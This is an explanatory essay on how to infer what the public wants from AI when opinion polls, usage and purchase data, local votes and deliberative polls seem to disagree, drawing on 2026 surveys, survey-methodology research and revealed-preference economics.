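# How to infer what publics want from AI when surveys, purchases and protests disagree

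## What is the disagreement, and what are the four signals?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and companies that build it need some idea of what the public wants from it. They can draw on four kinds of evidence, which conflicted in 2026: opinion surveys, people's use and purchases of AI, protests and local votes, and deliberative polls, in which a representative sample answers the same survey before and after studying and discussing the subject.

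In surveys, most Americans say AI is developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 US adults in late September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eight percent said it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Polls earlier in the year had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who found the pace too fast at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in May.

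Meanwhile, more than a billion people use AI. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, said in September that more than a billion people were active on its products each week (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Microsoft separately estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter (*The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 2026). Its next update raised the share to 18.8%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). That is about a billion users, since the world has somewhat more than five billion people aged 15 to 64. The estimate is rough because Microsoft extrapolates from activity on its own platforms to whole populations, and Our World in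 Data warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China (*Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

AI use has also been growing in the United States, where the complaints come from. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which draws on the same standing panel of Americans as the AP-NORC poll, found that the share using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025. The share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found rising use and worsening opinion in the same survey.

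AI models run in data centers, which are large halls of computers that use a lot of electricity. Local voters in the United States have rejected some of them, including in November 2026. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones anywhere in the country, and more oppose one in their own community, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

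A poll answer, a subscription and a ballot are usually answers to different questions. Two readings of the disagreement between them assume that the question is the same. One is that people say one thing and do another, so the polls are just talk. The other is that people are addicted to, or pressured into using, something they dislike.

### Who speaks, on what, and at what cost

A *signal*, in what follows, is any evidence from which someone infers a public's wishes. The four differ in several ways at once.

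| Signal | Who speaks | On what question | Cost to the speaker | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | A sample chosen to resemble the population | Whatever the pollster asks | A few minutes | What the respondent happens to know |
| Use and purchases | People with access to AI and some reason to use it | Whether this product is worth using now | Time, personal data, sometimes money | Experience of the product |
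| Protest and local votes | Those who turn out | Usually one project or measure, for or against | From a trip to the polls to months of meetings | Local detail, much of it from campaigners |
| Deliberative polls | A representative sample willing to attend | A set of policy proposals | Hours or days | Balanced briefing, discussion and questions to experts |

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, so they can easily answer carelessly or exaggerate. It also means that someone with no money, no vote in the county and no interest in chatbots counts as much as anyone else. Among the other signals, only the deliberative poll offers this.

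Use looks like harder evidence, because people give something up for it. For most of them the something is not money. Faisal reports over 100 million paying subscribers to ChatGPT, business accounts included, or roughly one weekly user in twelve; Friar describes the free service as supported by advertising. Nor is all of it voluntary. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, in which 44% of employed people used AI for work and 31% said that their job required it. An employee who uses a chatbot on the boss's orders has mainly revealed a preference for keeping the job. (The Rutgers sample came from an online panel that people opt into, which the researchers then weighted to match the population, so its percentages deserve somewhat less trust than AP-NORC's.)

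The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Respondents averaged 48% correct. Daily users averaged 49%, about what random guessing between two options would produce, though 82% of them said they understood the basics. People evidently learn what a product does for them by using it daily, but these results suggest they learn little else about AI. This matters when someone proposes to treat heavy users as the informed part of the public.

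People who go to a planning hearing or a protest show that they care enough to spend an evening on the issue, which a poll answer cannot show. But someone else has usually set the question. A ballot on a data center has no option for "yes, if the company pays for its own power lines". Deliberative polls allow such answers, and participants tend to leave with more conditional views than they arrived with. But what a few hundred people think after a weekend of study is a guide to what the country might think if it did the same, rather than to what it thinks now.

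### Stated and revealed preference

Economists have two terms for part of this difference. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when the answer has no direct consequence for them. A *revealed preference* is a want that an observer infers from a person's choice when that choice has real consequences.

Suppose a commuter says in a survey that she would rather take the train to work, but drives every morning. Her answer is her stated preference, and her driving is her revealed preference. She may have been flattering herself when she answered, or she may have had in mind a train that runs every ten minutes, while the one at her station runs every hour. Her driving shows that she prefers the car to the train she has. It doesn't show what she would do with a better timetable, or whether she would vote for a tax to pay for one.

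The same caution applies to chatbots. Someone who opens ChatGPT to draft a letter shows that, at that moment and that price, they prefer it to writing the letter alone or asking a friend. Their choice doesn't show whether they want AI development to slow down, because that wasn't one of the options.

Survey answers and deliberative polls measure stated preferences, while use and purchases measure revealed ones. Local votes fit neither category well. The result binds the town, but a single ballot almost never decides it, so a voter can express a feeling at little risk. Protesters definitely give something up, but it is very uncertain whether their protest will change anything.

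### Two decisions

The purpose of this evidence depends on who is deciding. There are two broad decisions, which people often conflate as "what the public wants from AI".

One question is how an AI model should behave, such as whether a chatbot should correct a mistake bluntly or gently, when it should refuse a request, and whether it should give an opinion on abortion if a user presses for one. Developers make most of these choices, and they rely on preference data, meaning people's ratings of AI responses or choices between them.

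The other decision, made mostly by governments, is what rules, sites and limits society should set. Many poll questions are about this decision. In the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would accept it as an assistant (34% in hiring and 26% in parole).

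A developer can learn almost nothing about how a chatbot should behave from the finding that 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and a county board weighing a data center can learn just as little from a million approving clicks on a chatbot's answers. The two decisions do overlap in places. Legislators can write rules on how chatbots talk to children, and companies have some control over the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of firms building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. Still, it helps to ask which of the two decisions a piece of evidence could inform.

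### The target quantity

For either decision, it helps to write down the *target quantity*, the exact thing the decision-maker needs to know. One example is "the share of US adults who would accept a given rule after hearing both sides", which specifies a population, a question and a condition. "What people think of AI" is too vague to be a target quantity.

Even factual estimates can seem to disagree until we check what each one measures. Rutgers found that 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool at some time and that 27% used AI every day. Microsoft estimates from its own data that 33% of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026. These figures do not conflict because they cover different periods and frequencies of use, but a headline writer can pick whichever suits the story.

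The spread in opinions can decide the outcome. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support dropped to 23% if the center added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50, so an official who quotes the 37% for a project that will raise bills is quoting the wrong figure. The 28% opposed is also hard to reconcile with the majority opposition that ABC News reported. The Politico figures leave 35% of respondents on neither side, and a poll that pushes such people to choose will find more opponents and more supporters than one that doesn't. The two polls also had different samples and dates.

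Two signals contradict each other only if they concern the same question and the same people. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. Stewart also wants the government to regulate AI companies and worries about what the technology does to children. A hypothetical colleague might go further. She uses a chatbot every day, tells a pollster that the rules should be stricter, and opposes a data center two miles from her house at a public hearing. She would appear in three datasets, once as a satisfied customer and twice as a critic, but her positions are consistent because they concern different questions. Her daily use reflects whether the tool saves her time, given that it exists. Her poll answer is about what companies should be free to do to everybody, and her opposition at the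 hearing is about whether this data center should be built on this road.

If she had instead told a pollster that she would accept the data center for an extra $5 a month, and then voted against it on exactly those terms, she would have contradicted herself or changed her mind, and it would be worth finding out why.

Many people seem to be like her, though headline percentages alone don't always show it. In the Rutgers survey, 27% use AI daily and 59% want strict regulation, but these could in principle be entirely separate groups. Larger shares have to overlap. If 72% of adults have used AI and 59% want it strictly regulated, at least 31% must be in both groups, because the shares add up to 131%. The survey also found that 48% of daily users are worried about AI, which makes roughly one adult in eight a worried daily user. ABC News found a similar mixture, with 57% of Americans calling AI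 bad for society and 50% calling it good for them personally. At least 7% must hold both opinions, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher.

### Which public?

Another flaw in the contrast between 64% and a billion is that it compares different populations. Even if all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States used ChatGPT each week, more than two-thirds of its 1.2 billion users would live elsewhere. The AP-NORC poll doesn't measure those people's views, and most of them have no vote on American law.

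"The public" can mean several groups. *Users* are the people a developer hears from most easily. *Citizens* include people who don't use AI but may have it judge their job applications. In the Rutgers survey, 28% of US adults had never used a major AI tool, and 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. A company that consulted only its customers would miss many of the people with a stake in that rule. *Neighbors* live beside a data center and bear local burdens that its users, mostly strangers, never see. They plainly have a stronger claim to be heard on where it is built than a user on another continent does, though it doesn't follow that they should have a veto.

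The preferences of *people in other countries* are the hardest to infer from behavior. According to Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore used AI, compared with an average of 16.2% across the Global South. Low use in a poor country may reflect dislike of AI, but it may just as easily reflect a weak connection, an expensive phone or a model that handles the local language badly. Usage figures alone don't separate people who have rejected AI from those who have never had the chance to try it.

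## What do opinion surveys about AI measure?

A respondent asked whether AI is developing too fast has a few seconds to decide what "AI" means, recall something relevant, form a judgment, and fit that judgment to one of the answers on offer. *The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) sets out these four steps. Many respondents don't have a view ready when they are asked, and political scientists have argued for sixty years about what their answers are worth.

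### Answers without a settled opinion

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Philip Converse, 1964) began the argument about what opinion surveys measure. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. On power and housing, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers would have predicted the 1960 ones less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on that question, and that most of the others had no view and picked an answer more or less at random.

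John Zaller argued more charitably in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people are ambivalent. In his account, they hold many *considerations*, or reasons for leaning one way or the other, picked up from news, politicians, friends and experience. A question brings a few of these to mind, and people base their answers on them.

Suppose 70% of a woman's considerations about AI favor slowing it down. If she answers based on whichever one comes to mind first, she will say "too fast" 70% of the time, and her answers in two separate interviews will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). She will look as fickle as the people Converse thought were guessing, even though she does lean toward slowing AI down.

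Converse's finding that thirteen people in twenty took the same side when asked again fits either theory. It would occur if 30% of people had fixed views and 70% answered at random, and also if everyone had mixed views and chose the side they leaned towards about 77% of the time. A poll result is mostly noise if most people are guessing, but if most are ambivalent it is a fair summary of what is on people's minds, though it will change with the news.

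Guessing can't explain most of the answers about AI. Only 8% of AP-NORC's respondents said AI was developing too slowly. If guessers split evenly among the three answers, a third of them would have said "too slowly", so guessers could make up at most 24% of the sample. This limit is rough, since people with no opinion may prefer the middle answer. Eileen Yam, who runs science surveys at Pew Research Center, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some AI questions when Pew allows it.

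Zaller's theory also helps explain an odd result from Rutgers University. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, though overall confidence had barely changed. Members of the two parties probably heard different things from their own politicians, rather than learning opposite facts about the technology.

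### How a pollster can change the result

If an answer depends on what comes to mind, it also depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five random-sample US surveys. The table adds figures for three of them from Semafor (for Gallup's survey), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, and ABC News (for the Ipsos poll it commissioned with the Washington Post).

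| Pollster, 2026 | What respondents judged | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% | About half |
| Annenberg, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

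The positive share runs from 9% to 42%, and much of that range comes from whether the pollster offered a middle answer. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, people could call AI's impact mixed. A majority did, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Ipsos' October poll didn't offer that option, and its negative share was 22 points higher and its positive share 32 points higher. Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures differ in the same way. The larger increase in the positive share suggests that the middle group contains more mild optimists than mild pessimists, but these were separate surveys with different wording, so the inference is tentative.

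A single word can also change what a survey measures. Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two in three American AI users don't trust AI tools but use them anyway. Yet in a separate question, most people familiar with AI said they trusted it to be accurate, and 89% trusted it to be fast. Respondents evidently understood "trust" differently when Ipsos asked about a particular quality.

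A poll's margin of error reflects neither problem. It covers only chance variation from sampling, not the effect of a missing answer option. Quinnipiac gave a margin of 3.3 points for its 1,397 respondents in March. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.6 points, and weighting usually accounts for the difference.

The order of questions matters because people may still be thinking about an earlier question when they answer a later one. In a classic 1948 study, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley had interviewers ask Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters. About 37% said yes when that question came first, and 73% did when it followed a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters. Asking about human extinction just before asking whether AI is good for society could probably make answers to the second question gloomier.

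*Agreement bias* is the tendency to say yes to any statement an interviewer reads out. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half of a sample whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. The other half heard the reverse claim, and about 57% agreed. The two figures add up to 117%, 17 points more than they would if everyone had agreed with only one of the claims. AI polls contain many statements that are easy to agree with. In the Rutgers survey, 77% wanted schools to disclose when AI evaluates students, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Subtracting all 17 points would still leave 60% in favor of disclosure.

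*Opt-in samples*, which consist of people who sign up to take surveys, can give very inaccurate results. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which one in five American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, and only 3% agreed. Part of the error comes from people who click through a survey for a small reward without reading it. The Rutgers figures also come from an opt-in panel, but on one point they closely match Quinnipiac's, whose interviewers called random telephone numbers. In the Rutgers survey, 28% of respondents had never used a major AI tool, and in Quinnipiac's, 27% had never used AI.

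The hardest error to fix is the missing trade-off. Most polls ask whether people want something without mentioning what they would give up for it. Quinnipiac tried to include a trade-off in September, and 86% of 1,202 adults supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, a slowdown is a benefit. To test the trade-off, a poll would need to name something those respondents value, such as a cheaper service or an earlier medical treatment, and specify how much of it they would lose under the standards.

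### Direction, intensity and priority

Polls are better at recording which side people are on than how much they care. A "yes" from someone who worries a great deal about AI counts the same as a "yes" from someone who had never thought about it before the pollster called.

When pollsters offer stronger answer options, the results suggest that pessimists feel more strongly about AI than optimists do. In the ABC News poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Asked about its effect on themselves, 15% chose extremely bad and 3% extremely good, although good and bad answers were almost equal overall. Respondents may differ, however, in what they mean by "extremely". In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser reads this as a belief that the risk exists, which seems too strong, since people can be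 somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. In the ABC News poll a month later, less than half as many, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction.

Priority is a different matter again. The share of Americans who treat AI as important falls steeply as the question forces them to choose:

- In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults considered AI guardrails important.
- About four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress*. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living.
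- In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, against 85% for the economy and 69% for health care, EconoTimes reported.
- Only 1% chose AI as the top priority for Congress in Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), a survey of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts.

A question that allows one answer mostly identifies the issue each person ranks first, so the last figure is weak evidence of indifference to AI. In the same list, only 2% chose the conflict with Iran, which 64% of adults in the October survey counted among their most important issues. In November, about four in ten voters chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). All other issues, including AI, shared the remaining three in ten.

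According to the polls, a legislator who supports AI rules will please most voters, but few will choose a candidate for that reason alone. A large majority with mild preferences can easily lose to a small group that cares more, which is one reason to look at protests and local votes as well.

### What stays the same across polls

Pessimists outnumber optimists in all five of Roser's surveys, despite the differences in wording. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

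The wish for more regulation also crosses party lines. Annenberg found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 74% in Quinnipiac's March survey said the government wasn't doing enough, up from 69% in April 2025. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The parties had swapped places on confidence in AI, but 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favored strict rules.

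The public can support AI regulation without much confidence in the regulators. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys from North America and Europe and found general support for regulation but modest trust in governments and technology companies.

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. But Pew's wording was not constant. In 2021 it defined AI for respondents and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Better evidence that opinion really shifted after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 comes from Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two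 surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults each, one in early 2022 and one in summer 2023. Both gave everyone the same definition of AI and then asked about the same decisions. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%.

Pew's national figure has stayed flat since 2023 because opposite changes in different age groups cancelled out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Over the same period, that share fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64 and hardly changed among those aged 65 and over (61% and 59%). Among adults under 30, the share more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026. The Gallup and ABC News surveys also found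 young adults more negative than average.

None of this carries over to the rest of the world. In Ipsos's 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach city dwellers who are richer and better educated than their neighbors, and willingness to agree with an interviewer varies between cultures. These problems could easily distort the ranking of countries, but they are unlikely to explain the whole contrast between regions.

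### Does ignorance discredit the wish for regulation?

In Rutgers surveys, the share of respondents who said they understood the basics of how AI works rose from 50% in late 2024 to 59% in 2026, but the average score on the factual statements was only 48%. That low score alone doesn't justify ignoring respondents' wish for strict regulation.

There is a reasonable case for ignoring uninformed opinions about AI. Someone who doesn't know what an AI model can do will struggle to say which rules would make it safer. People may favor "strict regulation" mainly because it sounds responsible, and those who agree on the phrase may want incompatible laws. A large sample won't cancel out errors if most people have taken the same mistaken idea from the same films and headlines.

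However, people can know what they want protected without knowing how to protect it. Most airline passengers can't explain how a wing works, but they reasonably want someone to inspect the aircraft. Similarly, people who want AI regulated partly want someone better informed to check it. Their ignorance is also no reason to prefer the opposite policy. If only knowledgeable people had a say, daily users would be excluded along with everyone else, because they scored hardly any better. Dreksler and colleagues add that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more worried about particular risks, so better knowledge wouldn't move opinion in only one direction.

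Quinnipiac's March survey asked who should evaluate medical scans even if AI had been proven more accurate than a human doctor. Eighty-one percent wanted AI and a doctor together, 14% a doctor alone and 3% AI alone. Some respondents may not have believed the premise. But many people apparently want a human involved for reasons that proof of AI's accuracy wouldn't change, such as having someone to question or hold responsible.

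The second argument is stronger for the aims of policy and the first for its means. A government can use a poll to learn whether people want human control over parole decisions and how much risk they say they will tolerate. It shouldn't use the same poll to choose between licensing AI models and making their developers liable for harm, because few respondents will have thought about the difference.

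### Would people stand by their answers?

A respondent who knows what she wants may still overstate how much she would give up for it. Economists call this *hypothetical bias*, the gap between the value people state in a survey and the value they show when real money is at stake. To measure it, experimenters ask one group what they would pay for something and have another group pay for it with real money.

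John List and Craig Gallet's *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (2001) pooled 29 such studies and found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), by James Murphy and colleagues, covered 28 studies and found a much lower median overstatement of 35%. A few very large overstatements had pulled the averages up. Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt's *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (2020) put the overstatement at 21%, based on 77 studies. That figure covers consumer goods, which people are used to buying; List and Gallet found larger gaps for public goods such as environmental protection.

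These results should make us wary of any AI poll in which people say they would give something up. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 80% said they wouldn't take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Delivery and ride-hailing drivers already get much of their work from software, and some of that 80% would surely do the same if they needed money for rent. But we can't adjust the 59% who want strict regulation by dividing it by 1.35 or three, because those ratios concern amounts of money. The Rutgers question didn't ask anyone to pay, and the closest real act to supporting a rule in a poll is voting for it.

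Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared survey answers with real votes in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (2015). Some Swiss towns used to decide by secret ballot whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's attributes, such as origin, education and age. The researchers showed similar descriptions of invented applicants to Swiss survey respondents and asked whom they would accept. They compared how much each attribute changed the survey choices with how much it had changed the real votes. The most accurate design asked respondents to compare two applicants side by side, and its estimates were within about two percentage points of the real effects on average. Estimates from other designs and from a sample of students were less accurate.

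That result is impressive, because people have reason to hide their prejudices on this subject. A pollster could copy the method for AI by showing respondents pairs of proposed laws that differ in cost, scope and enforcer, and asking which they would vote for. The Swiss evidence supports trusting such a survey to show which features win or lose votes, but gives less support for trusting its estimate of the total share who would vote yes. The Swiss voters also had a leaflet with the relevant facts in front of them, unlike most people answering a telephone poll about AI.

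## What do use and purchases of AI reveal?

Many economists would rather watch what people buy than ask them what they want. Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938) set out a theory for studying consumers through their purchases alone.

### From a choice to a preference

If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, then on Samuelson's account she has revealed that she prefers A to B. In symbols, she reveals this preference when she buys x and p·x ≥ p·y, where p is the list of prices and x and y are the quantities in A and B. Samuelson also required her choices to be consistent, so she should later buy B only if she can no longer afford A. Economists call this requirement the *weak axiom of revealed preference*.

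A hypothetical student has $20 a month to spend. A chatbot subscription costs $20 and a music service costs $10. She buys the chatbot, which shows that she prefers it to music plus $10. The next month the chatbot's price drops to $15, but she buys the music service and keeps the other $10. She could have had the chatbot with $5 to spare, so she has broken the axiom. Her exams may be over, or the chatbot may have been less useful than she had hoped, but her purchases alone don't show why she switched.

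In this example, an observer has to assume that the student could realistically have taken the alternative, that she knew what she was getting, and that her wants stayed the same over the months being compared. At least one of these assumptions is often false for people who use AI.

### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes choose what they don't prefer. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. If the first boy had chosen and taken the small apple, an economist watching him would have concluded that he liked small apples, when he was only being polite.

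In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen complained that economists overrated the difficulty of asking people what they want and underrated the difficulty of inferring it from their behavior. People sometimes act on a principle even though another available choice would leave them better off, which Sen called *commitment*. They also act out of habit, or choose from a short list drawn up by someone else, as when a bank replaces its telephone line with a chatbot.

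Economists have several replies. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that a "preference" in economics is just a short description of what someone chooses, and that economists use it to predict choices, not to measure happiness. This answers Sen, but it means that a government trying to learn what the public wants from AI could use preferences to forecast what people will click on, but not to infer that they would be glad of it.

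Another reply is to describe the options in more detail. If "a small apple, taken politely" is a different option from "a small apple", the boy chose what he preferred after all. But with descriptions this detailed, any choice fits some set of preferences, so the choice is no longer evidence of anything.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested a compromise in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They still used people's choices as the evidence of what is good for them, but excluded choices made in conditions that gave independent reason to think the chooser misunderstood the options. This seems the most useful approach for AI, where it means finding out how each kind of use came about before counting it as evidence of what people want.

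### The price of a month without AI

Most people pay nothing for AI, so its price is a poor measure of what it is worth to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that worth by asking Americans what it would take for them to stop using it. They estimated *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have, and used it to calculate *consumer surplus*, a product's worth to its users beyond what they pay for it.

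In March 2026, 2,000 US adults who had used generative AI took a survey, and 1,908 remained in the sample after data checks. Each respondent was asked whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. A single yes or no doesn't reveal the smallest sum that person would accept, but the share who accept each offer shows how that minimum varies across the group.

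The researchers fitted a *logit model*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

Pr(accept offer p) = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here α and β are numbers chosen to fit the answers, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. Half of users accept when the expression in brackets is zero. That happens when ln p = −α/β, so the median willingness to accept is exp(−α/β), which came to $11.48. The mean is the area under the demand curve, found by adding up the share who would still refuse at every price from zero to $500:

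mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − Λ(α + β ln p)] dp = $124.50

Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied this by the number of users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

The March estimate counted 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 as users, so it left out everyone over 64. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The estimate rose because there were more users, even though the value per user fell slightly.

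The mean is about eleven times the median, and the shape of the curve explains why. Setting α to about −1.0 and β to about 0.41 reproduces both published figures. With those values, the model gives roughly these answers:

| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would accept |
|---|---|
| $1 | 27% |
| $10 | 49% |
| $20 | 56% |
| $50 | 65% |
| $100 | 71% |
| $200 | 76% |
| $500 | 82% |

Half of users would give up all chatbots for a month for about $11. If every user valued AI at this median, the total value would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. On the fitted curve, the 29% of users who would turn down $100 account for roughly nine-tenths of the total. How often a person used AI was the strongest predictor of a high value, and the median for regular users was about $37 higher than for infrequent users.

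This matters for politics because elections give each person one vote, while consumer surplus gives more weight to people who put a higher dollar value on AI. Suppose a government offered each user $50 to accept a month-long shutdown of AI tools and let the users vote on it. About 65% would vote yes if they voted in line with their answers, even though users valued the loss at $124.50 on average.

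The mean also depends heavily on the maximum offer the researchers chose, because the area under a curve with β below 1 grows without limit as that maximum rises. Raising the maximum from $500 to $1,000 would increase the mean to about $200, and lowering it to $200 would cut the mean to about $65. The researchers call their $500 cap conservative because some people would refuse even that, but the curve probably overstates how many people place a very high value on AI. It implies that about 18% of respondents would refuse $500, and only 12% did.

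It is also unclear how much the median grew. The paper puts the July 2025 median at about $3.40 in some passages and $2.27 in others, so the median rose either about threefold or about fivefold in eight months. The mean has no such discrepancy and rose from $98 to $124.50.

The $172 billion estimate comes from an experiment about giving something up, but it rests on survey answers rather than observed behavior. Nobody received the money they were asked about or lost access to ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical bias remains a concern. They hope the bias was similar in both years, which would make the change between years more reliable than either year's estimate.

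Asking what people would accept to give up AI, rather than what they would pay for it, probably raises the figure as well. People usually demand more to give something up (their willingness to accept, or WTA) than they would pay to get it (their willingness to pay, or WTP). WTA was about seven times WTP on average in the studies that John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell collected in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (2002). WTA is the right measure for a proposal to take AI away from people who have it, but a poor guide to what they would pay.

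Researchers can test such answers by acting on some of them. In earlier research on Facebook, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers told participants that they would select some of them at random and carry out their choices, paying those selected who had agreed to give up the site. Doing the same for AI would be harder, because researchers would have to check that people were staying away from dozens of tools.

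Even a perfect estimate of what AI is worth to its users would omit *externalities*, the costs and benefits that one person's choice has for others. The researchers say they leave these out. If someone lives beside a data center and never uses a chatbot, the noise doesn't change the $172 billion, however much it bothers her. The researchers also asked each person about giving up AI while others kept using it. People who use it only to keep up with others might lose much less if everyone stopped.

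### What people pay for

Card payments are much closer to what Samuelson had in mind. Egan, Russel and colleagues examined 114 billion card transactions by 174 million US consumers in *Competition in Generative AI* (2026). In April 2026, about 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one major AI service, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. Consumers earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, so inferring what the public wants from subscriptions gives extra weight to high earners.

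In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, a quarter of AI users said they had a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of working-age adults. The survey counted employer-paid subscriptions, which the card data excluded. The rest of the gap may come from the survey's online panel, whose members are probably keener on technology than most people.

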